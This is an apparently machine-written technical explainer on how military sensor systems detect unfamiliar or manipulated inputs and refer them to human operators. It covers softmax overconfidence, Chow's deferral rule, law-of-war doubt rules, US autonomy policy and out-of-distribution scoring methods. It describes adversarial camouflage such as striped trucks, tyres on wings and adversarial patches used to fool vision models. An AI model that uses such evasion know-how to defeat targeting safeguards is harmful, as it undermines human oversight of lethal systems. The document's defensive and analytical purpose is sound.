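# Flagging suspicious inputs in military perception systems and handing them to a human operator

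## What it means for a military sensor system to flag a suspicious input

A military perception system takes in data from cameras, radar or sonar and reports which objects the data show and where they are. Armed forces use such systems to search satellite images for vehicles, follow traffic from drones, look for underwater threats and guide some missiles in the last part of their flight. Most current systems are built around a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples. The model becomes less reliable when an input differs from those examples. Weather, a new camera or an enemy who wants the model to fail can cause such a difference.

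One safeguard is an anomaly detector, a second component that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar or manipulated. The system can then withhold its answer, take more time, or pass the input to a human operator.

### One frame, from sensor to decision

When a surveillance drone films a road, each frame of the video is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The object detector, the model that finds and labels objects in sensor data, turns the grid into a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system drops boxes that score below a set threshold. A tracker then links boxes that seem to show the same object in successive frames into a track with a speed and a direction. People use the track to decide what to do next. An analyst might log it, a commander might ask for a closer look, or someone might approve a strike.

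One real example comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to imagery. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in 2020 at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, when a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers checked and confirmed the suggestion, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

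Commercial products often split the object detector's work into stages. Sightline Intelligence, which makes video-processing software for drones, describes its own stages in the trade outlet Unmanned Systems Technology. A first model picks out regions of interest and is tuned to miss as little as possible. A classifier then names what each region holds. Simple rules about size, motion and persistence remove implausible results, and a further filter rejects objects that do not resemble the training data.

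That last filter is an anomaly detector, and it could also sit elsewhere in the chain. It could come before the object detector and check whole frames, for instance for a failing sensor, or come after the tracker and check for tracks that make no sense, such as a truck that becomes a bus from one frame to the next. An anomaly detector that checks only boxes will raise no alarm if the object detector misses a vehicle altogether, because there is no box to check.

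### Why a classifier answers even when it has no basis

A classifier computes one raw score for each class it knows and then turns the scores into percentages. The usual conversion is the softmax function. For raw scores z₁ to z_K, the confidence in class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax percentages always add up to 100, with no share for "none of these". Suppose a classifier has three classes (tank, truck and car) and a picture of a tank gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "tank" 94%. A piece of farm machinery that matches none of the classes well might get raw scores of 2, −1 and −2. Softmax again gives "tank" 94%, because it depends only on the gaps between the scores, which are the same in both cases.

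Training does not fix this, because it adjusts the model to separate the classes in the training set and does not constrain its output for anything else. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research laboratory, describes the alternative, in which the system can either assign a new input to an existing class or reject it. Developers have to build in the option to reject. Object detectors have a partial version of it, since they can return no box, but they learn what empty background looks like from the same training images. They may therefore give an unfamiliar object a confident wrong label or return no box for it.

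In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test in which an experimental target recogniser gave wrong labels with high confidence, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own confidence was 90%. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and here the two differed by 65 percentage points. These figures come from one official's spoken summary, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. The test still shows why a system cannot rely on the object detector's own confidence to raise the alarm.

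### Natural change, unknown objects and manipulation

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the model was trained on, whether or not anyone deliberately made it that way. Such inputs can arise in several ways, which call for different remedies.

In the most common case, the objects stay the same but the conditions change. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a software toolkit for checking machine-learning data, notes that seasons change and sensors degrade, and calls this a planning assumption for systems with a long service life. Maven shows the size of the effect. According to 2024 Bloomberg figures, repeated in an article that Nordot syndicated, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The software may have improved since then. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, also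 lists dense foliage and changeable desert terrain as difficulties.

Sometimes a new object appears in familiar conditions. Ward, Borden and colleagues studied this problem for ships, since rare types may have few or no training images, and they note that neural networks in related work mislabeled such objects with high confidence. The same danger exists on land. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) that a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. His remark appears in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a report on a third source of trouble, the enemy.

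A manipulated input is one that an adversary has altered, physically or electronically, to mislead the system. In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes, while Ukrainian drones were hunting trucks far behind the front. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", although a human can easily recognise them. The stripes may be intended to keep the system from reporting the truck at all. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* explains that a distorted truck may fail to reach the confidence that an attack requires. These are experts' inferences from photographs, and neither report includes measurements of how well the stripes work. An older method is better supported. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer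 of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres laid on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft.

Stripes and tyres only make an object look unusual. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a model miss or mislabel an object. A decoy, by contrast, is a real object, such as a dummy vehicle or a cheap drone, made to look like a target. The better the decoy, the more closely it resembles the training data, so an anomaly detector that flags only unfamiliar inputs may miss it.

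The right response to a flagged input depends on its cause. Snow requires waiting and, in time, new training data. An unknown vessel requires someone who can identify it. A manipulated truck suggests that the enemy has studied the system and that more manipulated trucks may be near. But an alarm for unfamiliarity doesn't identify the cause, and the anomaly detector may rate a striped truck and a snow-covered one as equally unusual.

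An alarm also does not prove that the object detector is wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested the link between alarms and errors on radar images. They trained networks to tell ten kinds of target apart in simulated images with heavy noise added, set an anomaly detector to flag about 1% of familiar images, and then gave four of the networks other material. The anomaly detector correctly flagged every photograph of small everyday objects and every image of pure noise. It also flagged 16% to 32% of real radar images of the same ten targets, depending on the network. The networks had labelled 52% to 78% of those flagged images correctly, compared with 76% to 92% of the unflagged ones. The anomaly detector flagged 48% to 92% of clean simulated images, although the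 networks labelled 91% to 99% of all the clean images correctly.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that their method is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can do its task. On the real images, the model was wrong more often when an image was flagged, but discarding every flagged image would still have thrown away mostly correct answers. The method used to score unfamiliarity also matters, and the study reports results for only one.

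Some wrong targets involve no suspicious input. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN, according to Air Force Times, that the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence from before the building's use changed. If that account is correct, the error was in a database, and a check on sensor images would not have found it.

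### What the system can do, and how the alarm can go wrong

A system abstains when it gives no classification, or takes no action, on an input. Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile that Ukraine has used, does this in a simple form. Its infrared seeker compares the scene ahead with stored imagery, according to The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands*. If the missile cannot locate its target, it diverts to a crash point to avoid collateral damage, according to UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine*. This test is narrower than general anomaly detection because the missile looks for one known target, but the principle of having a fallback ready is the same.

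Abstaining does not suit every situation. A missile in flight has to go somewhere, and a defensive system that stops responding leaves its crew exposed. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, write that such systems should indicate low confidence but "cannot simply freeze". Slowing down is often better. A drone can circle and film the object from another side, or the system can wait for more frames before deciding. In what engineers call degraded mode, a system may take only a reduced set of actions while its inputs are in doubt. Choosing those actions is as much a matter of policy and law as of engineering.

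The system can also refer the input to a human operator for a decision, which the literature also calls handoff or deferral. Air Force Times reports that Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times they always leave the final strike decision to an operator. That rule covers every strike, whereas referral after an alarm selects particular inputs for scrutiny. Both require a communications link to an operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed, that ten drones cut their communications link in a test, searched for targets and struck with no human input. A drone without that link could still abstain or slow down, but it could not refer an input to an operator.

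The anomaly detector can fail in two ways. A false alarm flags an ordinary input, which takes up an operator's time and may delay action against a real target. A miss leaves a suspicious input unflagged, which lets a wrong label influence a decision. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of suspicious inputs that do. Making an anomaly detector more sensitive usually raises both rates. Both kinds of error are separate from mistakes by the object detector. If the object detector labels a disguised truck as a shed and the anomaly detector flags the input, the anomaly detector has worked even though the object detector has failed.

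### What the public record shows

At least one company openly sells this function. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Releases Software Version 3.10.2 Supporting Edge-Based ISR* (2026) announces "Out-of-Distribution (OOD) classification", a layer that filters out objects that do not match the trained model. It runs on processors small enough for light drones. The company says the filter reduces false positives and increases operators' trust, but the announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders cannot check these claims. It also describes filtering, which is abstention, and does not mention sending rejected objects to anyone. An enemy could benefit if the filter removed a manipulated truck without alerting an operator. Sightline also claims that its next release will produce fewer nuisance alerts, according to Defense Advancement's *New AI Training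 Tools Sightline 3.11 for Mission-Adaptive Edge AI*.

The US Navy has bought related tools for the underwater drones that search for threats. In Project AMMO, five companies built tools to monitor and update the drones' recognition models, and ExecutiveBiz reported in 2024 that the tools would move into production. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, lists them in its catalogue. Its entry *Fiddler Labs* describes a tool that detects data drift, and its entry *Arize Ai* includes adversarial activity among the reasons for quick updates. Fiddler AI, one of the vendors, claims that the toolset cut update time from six months to a few days.

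According to DataEval, drift detection checks whether a batch of data as a whole still resembles the training data, while out-of-distribution detection judges a single input, which is what an operator also has to do. A drift check can reveal that the seabed in a new area differs from that in the old area, but one manipulated image among thousands would hardly change its result.

The public knows less about the largest fielded systems. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts its capacity at 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before large language models were added. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes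 an artillery targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each item. In Maven, a flag marks a possible target, not a doubtful input. None of these accounts describes an anomaly detector in Maven, which may mean that it has none or that the Pentagon does not discuss it. Secrecy is understandable, since an enemy who knew the alarm threshold could try to stay under it. When asked about Russian camouflage, the Ukrainian defence-technology body Brave1 had "no comment on the specifics". Outsiders therefore have no error rates from operations, no count of referrals and no record of how often operators overrule an alarm.

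### An invented day of surveillance

The real numbers are missing, so this example uses invented ones. A force flies twenty surveillance drones over a region for a ten-hour day, and their object detectors report 20,000 detections. Each sighting of an object counts as one detection, however many video frames the object appears in. That makes 1,000 detections per drone and 2,000 an hour across the fleet, or one every 1.8 seconds.

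The enemy has manipulated ten of the 20,000 inputs. For simplicity, the other 19,990 count as ordinary, even if snow or an unfamiliar tractor makes some of them look strange. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are truly suspicious, is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%. The force does not know how many inputs were manipulated, or which ones.

Operators cannot check every detection by hand, because at one minute each this would take 333 hours for each day of flying. Spot checks are little better, since an operator who examined 100 detections at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the ten. An anomaly detector could narrow the search if enough of its alarms are real. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision, and with a base rate this low, it depends heavily on how the engineers set the alarm threshold.

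## Deciding in advance what the system does when in doubt

An alarm helps only if the system, or someone watching it, then does something different. The fleet in the example above reports a detection every 1.8 seconds, which leaves no time to debate each alarm. The people who buy and build the system therefore have to choose its responses beforehand and write them into a requirement that testers can check.

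A requirement for handling uncertain inputs should be specific enough to test. "The system shall handle uncertain inputs safely" fails because no test could show that a system had broken it. A testable requirement for a surveillance drone might be as follows. If the anomaly detector raises an alarm on the same vehicle in three of five looks, the drone must film the vehicle from another angle within 30 seconds. If the alarm persists, the drone must send the images to an operator. If no operator answers within two minutes, the drone must record the vehicle as unidentified and keep it off any list of targets.

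These numbers are invented, but a tester could check each one. The wording also specifies what the system does if the operator doesn't respond, a case that is easy to leave out and matters most when communications fail. A complete requirement would also state who may override the response and how the system returns to normal afterwards.

### A ladder of responses

The possible responses run from changing almost nothing to giving up the mission.

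| Response | What the system does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and log | Carries on, and records the input and the alarm for later study | A wrong label can still influence decisions |
| Gather another look | Takes more frames, changes its angle or uses another sensor | Time and fuel |
| Slow down | Leaves more time between a detection and any action | A real target may move away |
| Refer | Sends the input to an operator and waits for a decision | Operator time, and a working link |
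| Hold | Takes no action against the object while the doubt lasts | A real target may escape or attack |
| End the mission | Returns to base or diverts to a safe point | The rest of the mission, and sometimes the vehicle |

Each fallback response needs resources that may be unavailable, so the requirement has to name a substitute. For example, a drone that has lost its link could hold instead of referring the input to an operator. The system also need not escalate one step at a time. A camera that returns pure noise may justify an immediate return to base.

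### The same alarm on three systems

A sensible default for a surveillance drone is to take another look, because it can circle and a wrong label does no direct harm until someone acts on it. Many alarms will only need to be logged. The danger arises if people planning a strike later receive the track without the alarm. The alarm should therefore be required to stay attached to the track, and the system should have to refer the case to an operator before anyone uses that track to choose a target.

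A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses one example, the Switchblade 600, whose operator keeps control until the final dive. Near civilians, such a weapon should keep circling and refer the decision to its operator as soon as an alarm sounds, since circling uses little besides battery power. If the battery runs low before the operator answers, the munition should end the mission at an empty spot chosen before launch. A munition that starts its dive 500 metres away and flies at 50 metres a second hits the ground in ten seconds, which leaves almost no time for a referral, so the requirement should make it resolve any alarm before the dive begins.

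A short-range defence under attack faces the opposite problem. A missile detected 6 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge a referral uses half of that, and the interceptor needs part of the rest to reach the missile. If the defence held fire on every unfamiliar object, an enemy could get a missile through by making it look odd. A more workable default is to continue the engagement against anything that moves like an incoming weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it. That default risks shooting down friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

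### When a referral is worth its cost

Chow's rule is a standard way to decide whether a system should keep its label for an input or refer the input to a human operator. C. K. Chow developed it in papers published in 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing.

Let p be the probability that the model's label is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong label and R the cost of a referral. A right label costs nothing, and for the moment the operator always decides correctly. If the system keeps its label, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. A referral costs R in every case. The system should therefore refer when

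(1 − p) × E > R, or equivalently p < 1 − R/E.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty for a referral to the penalty for an error, so the units can be arbitrary. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 2 for a referral, the threshold is 1 − 2/100 = 0.98, and the system refers every label with a confidence below 0.98 to the operator. If the referral penalty is 10, the threshold falls to 0.90. A label with a confidence of 0.95 has an expected error penalty of 5, so the system refers it when the referral penalty is 2 but not when it is 10.

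The rule can also stop the system from ever referring an input. With three classes, the most probable class always has a probability of at least one third. If the penalty for a referral is more than two thirds of the penalty for an error, the threshold falls below one third, so the most probable class always exceeds it.

Operators make mistakes too. If an operator decides wrongly with probability h, the expected cost of a referral becomes R + h × E, and the threshold becomes 1 − R/E − h. With an error cost of 100, a referral cost of 2 and an operator who errs 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.93. The 5% figure may be too low, because operators tend to receive the hard cases.

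The same calculation applies to other options on the ladder, such as taking another look, which Chow's original choice leaves out. Suppose another look costs 1 and halves the chance of error. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected cost is 5 for keeping the label and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for taking another look. The system should therefore refer the input if a referral costs 2, but take another look if a referral costs 10.

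### Where the rule breaks down

Chow's rule requires p to be the true probability that a label is right, but a model supplies only its own confidence. In the Air Force test described earlier, the target recogniser's confidence was 90%, but it was right perhaps 25% of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, it would have kept its labels at an expected loss of 75 each, compared with 10 for a referral.

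Unfamiliar objects cause a related failure. The classifier in the earlier example gave both a real tank and a piece of farm machinery a 94% score for "tank", so any threshold would refer either both or neither to the operator. Engineers can adjust a model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar test images, but that match may not hold on other kinds of images. Chow's calculation also assumes that the right answer is one of the known classes. These limits are the practical reason to let an alarm from the anomaly detector trigger a response by itself, however confident the object detector is.

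The simple formula also gives every error the same penalty. Suppose instead that a system sorting vehicles into military and civilian has a penalty of 1,000 for labelling a civilian bus as military, 50 for labelling a military truck as civilian, and 10 for a referral. Let q be the probability that the vehicle is military. The label "military" has an expected penalty of (1 − q) × 1,000, which is at most 10 only if q is at least 0.99. The label "civilian" has an expected penalty of q × 50, which is at most 10 only if q is at most 0.20. The system should therefore refer the vehicle to the operator when q is between 0.20 and 0.99.

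A single threshold of 0.90 would work badly here because the system would accept "military" at a probability of 0.95, where the expected loss is 50, and refer a vehicle with an 85% chance of being civilian, where the expected loss from keeping the label is only 7.5. These losses can also change within hours. The loss from a referral rises as operators' queues grow, and the loss from an error rises when a convoy of refugees enters the area.

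### Doubt in the law of war

Anyone who sets E for a weapon has to weigh a civilian's death against minutes of an operator's time. The law of war limits which ratios commanders can choose, because it has rules for cases of doubt. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, if an attacker doubts whether a building that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

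These duties fit the upper part of the ladder well. Another look or a referral can verify a target, and holding fire or ending the mission suspends or cancels an attack. None of the articles gives a percentage at which doubt begins, and states read them differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. It added that the article does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

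The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and the revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the US position close to the protocol's, but the manual does not specify how strong that information must be.

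The legal rules concern the attackers' doubts, and a model's score is only one piece of evidence available to them. The system may flag a truck painted in zebra stripes that no human doubts is military, and fail to flag a building that became a school after the last database update. But a commander who sees an alarm and strikes without checking would struggle to argue that he did everything feasible.

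### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has a clause similar to the upper rungs of the ladder. A weapon with autonomous functions must complete an engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Senior officials must check that the design meets this requirement before most autonomous weapons enter formal development.

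A broken constraint triggers the clause, which does not mention confidence or unfamiliar inputs. It therefore covers an anomaly alarm only if someone has made the alarm a constraint, for instance by forbidding engagement while an alarm is active. The same document offers some support for doing so. Its definition of failure includes spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, and before fielding, officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment and data. It also states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets, so like Chow's rule, it allows some risk of error in return for a weapon that still works. It requires tests against adversaries who adapt, and leaves the detailed procedures to official test manuals.

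Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "any tank of this model" does not count as a selection. Suppose a munition loses sight of the selected truck behind some trees and then finds a truck of the same type. Both trucks may closely resemble the model's training data, but if the munition attacks the wrong one, it has engaged a target that nobody selected. The requirement should treat doubt about whether it is the same truck as a reason to refer the decision to the operator.

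The Department of Defense's directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so the clause would not bind the twenty surveillance drones in the earlier example, even if their reports led to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The clause does apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging objects such as incoming missiles, and not people. However, these weapons are exempt from the senior review that would check compliance. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent.

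The clause may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September. None appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause survives.

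The memorandum gives reasons to expect either outcome. It requires AI to be robust outside its intended operating conditions and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. But it also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and provides for a classified annex, which could hold rules the public never sees. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress suspect the administration of wanting to weaken safety protocols and human input.

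Congress could put a similar safeguard into law. A Senate committee's defence bill would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that return control to a human (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing data on how alarms perform. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By 17 November, the House had passed its bill, the full Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*). Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version first.

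The Pentagon still has to get a directive's rules to the engineers. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, a team that has not planned any monitoring has probably not decided what should happen when the system raises an alarm.

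### Human decision or speed

New Pentagon targeting doctrine could change the starting point for these decisions. The Pentagon approved the document in April 2026 without announcing it, and it is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to those "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike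 targets.

If a system in doubt refers a strike to a human and nobody responds, the strike doesn't happen when a human has to start it, but goes ahead when the machine starts it and a human only monitors. A ladder with a firm "hold" rung would restore the older default of no strike, but only for suspicious inputs, and would leave the faster process in place for the rest.

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for flagged inputs. The model was tested on familiar data, so its test results offer little assurance about an input that triggers an alarm. An operator may recognise a school bus or a painted truck at once, and can answer for the decision afterwards. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. UN Secretary-General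 António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and organisations seek regulation or a ban. But the United States and Russia forced negotiators at the United Nations to drop a draft framework's requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS.

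Advocates of speed answer that delay also kills people. A crew may not survive waiting for an operator's verdict on an incoming missile, and an enemy who accepts more risk of error may shoot first. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying on 30 September, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He was announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to supply drones and robots across the US military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. That leaves time to specify in the requirements for its systems what they should do when in doubt.

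An operator can also approve the machine's output without judging it, like the Maven targeter who kept clicking "accept". Referring a decision to an operator improves it only if the operator has enough time and information to reach a different answer from the machine's.

The argument from speed is strong for a ship's defences that have 20 seconds to act, and weak for a munition that can circle above a village for several more minutes. The hardest case is an attack drone hunting a mobile missile launcher beyond the reach of its radio link. If its anomaly detector raises an alarm, the drone cannot consult an operator, and if it holds fire, the launcher may fire and drive away. The 2023 clause requires the drone to break off if the alarm counts as a constraint. Commanders who expect enemy jamming will then be tempted to leave the alarm out of the constraints, or to set its threshold so high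 that it rarely sounds.

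## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An anomaly detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Every response to an alarm, from taking another look to cancelling a strike, depends on the detector scoring the right inputs as suspicious. Some scores can be computed from the classifier's output alone, while others require its training images, several copies of the model, or a second model trained on ordinary data.

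### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's highest percentage:

MSP(x) = max p_k, taken over all classes k.

A low value counts as suspicious. The score needs no extra computation, because the classifier computes these percentages anyway. Its weakness is that it discards the overall level of the raw scores, as the farm machinery example showed.

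The energy score keeps that level. For raw scores z₁ to z_K, which engineers call logits, it is

E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Large raw scores produce a very negative energy, so a higher energy counts as more suspicious.

Suppose a classifier gives one image logits of 8, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to about 2,991. The top softmax probability is 2,981/2,991, or 0.997, and the energy is −log(2,991), or about −8. A second image gets logits of 18, 12 and 11. Each is 10 higher, which multiplies every exponential by about 22,000. That factor cancels out in the softmax, so the top probability is still 0.997, but the energy is now about −18. The tank and the farm machinery, which had indistinguishable softmax scores, have energies of about −4.1 and −2.1, so a threshold of −3 would separate them.

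*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the energy score as a replacement for softmax confidence. It shows that log MSP(x) = E(x) + z_max, where MSP(x) is the softmax confidence, E(x) is the energy and z_max is the largest logit. Adding z_max cancels the overall level of the logits, so softmax confidence doesn't reflect it. In the paper's example, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. However, a strange vehicle that produces high logits will have low energy and won't be flagged.

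### Distance to the training data

The layers before a network's final layer convert the image into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same class usually have similar features, so an image is probably unfamiliar if its features are far from those of every training image.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average of a class, relative to how much the training images vary:

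D_k(x) = √[(f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k)]

Here f is the image's list of features, μ_k is the average list for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The anomaly score is the smallest D_k over all classes. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, an image that differs from the average by 4 in only the first feature has a distance of 4. An image that differs by 4 in only the second has a distance of 1, because differences of that size are common in that feature.

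This method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. If trucks filmed from the front and from the side form two clouds, the average lies in the empty space between them, and an odd object that lands there will get a low unfamiliarity score.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption. Rainey and colleagues used one in their radar study, with 256 features per image. The procedure rescales every list of features to length 1 and finds the distance from each reference image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others. Engineers sort these distances and choose a cut-off based on the intended false alarm rate. With 10,000 reference images and a rate of 1%, the cut-off is the 9,900th smallest distance. The anomaly detector flags a new image if its k-th nearest neighbour is farther away than the cut-off. Setting k to 1, 10 or 100 made little difference in most tests. The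 method has to keep the reference features in memory and search them for every new image, which could matter on a small drone.

### Disagreement and reconstruction error

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to agree on inputs like their training data and may diverge elsewhere. A common measure of their disagreement is

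I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)],

where M is the number of models, p_m is the list of class probabilities from model m and p̄ is the average of these lists. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose one model gives "tank" 94% and "truck" 6%, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's entropy is 0.23, so the disagreement is about 0.47. If both models had given 50% to each class, the disagreement would be zero. The measure can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar object from a blurred one that every model finds ambiguous. But running five models takes about five times the computing power, and models with the same training data can all make the same mistake.

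Reconstruction error comes from a separate model, an autoencoder, which compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on ordinary data, so it should rebuild ordinary inputs well and strange ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² = Σ |x_i − x̂_i|².

If three pixels have brightness values of 5, 7 and 2 and the autoencoder returns 5, 6 and 4, the squared differences add up to a score of 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. The score can be high for a detailed but ordinary scene that is hard to rebuild, such as a crowded harbour, and low for a plain but unfamiliar object that is easy to rebuild.

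### How to tell whether a score works

Researchers usually judge a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score usually ranks the ordinary input as more suspicious. Suppose three ordinary images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

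A high AUROC does not guarantee that an alarm works at the threshold the engineers chose. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of five types of military vehicle and treated five other types as unknown. They set the alarm threshold at the largest Mahalanobis distance found in the training data. With 1,784 training images, the AUROC was 0.93, but the alarm caught only 9% of the unknown vehicles. With 90 training images, the AUROC was 0.80, and the same rule flagged every unknown vehicle along with more than 99% of the known ones.

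A risk-coverage curve is a more practical measure, showing how many errors the system avoids by handing its most suspicious inputs to the operator. Coverage is the share of inputs whose labels the system keeps, and risk is the share of those kept labels that are wrong. To draw the curve, engineers sort the inputs from least to most suspicious and calculate the risk as they keep more of them. If the suspicion score is useful, the risk stays low until coverage is nearly complete, whereas a useless score produces a flat curve.

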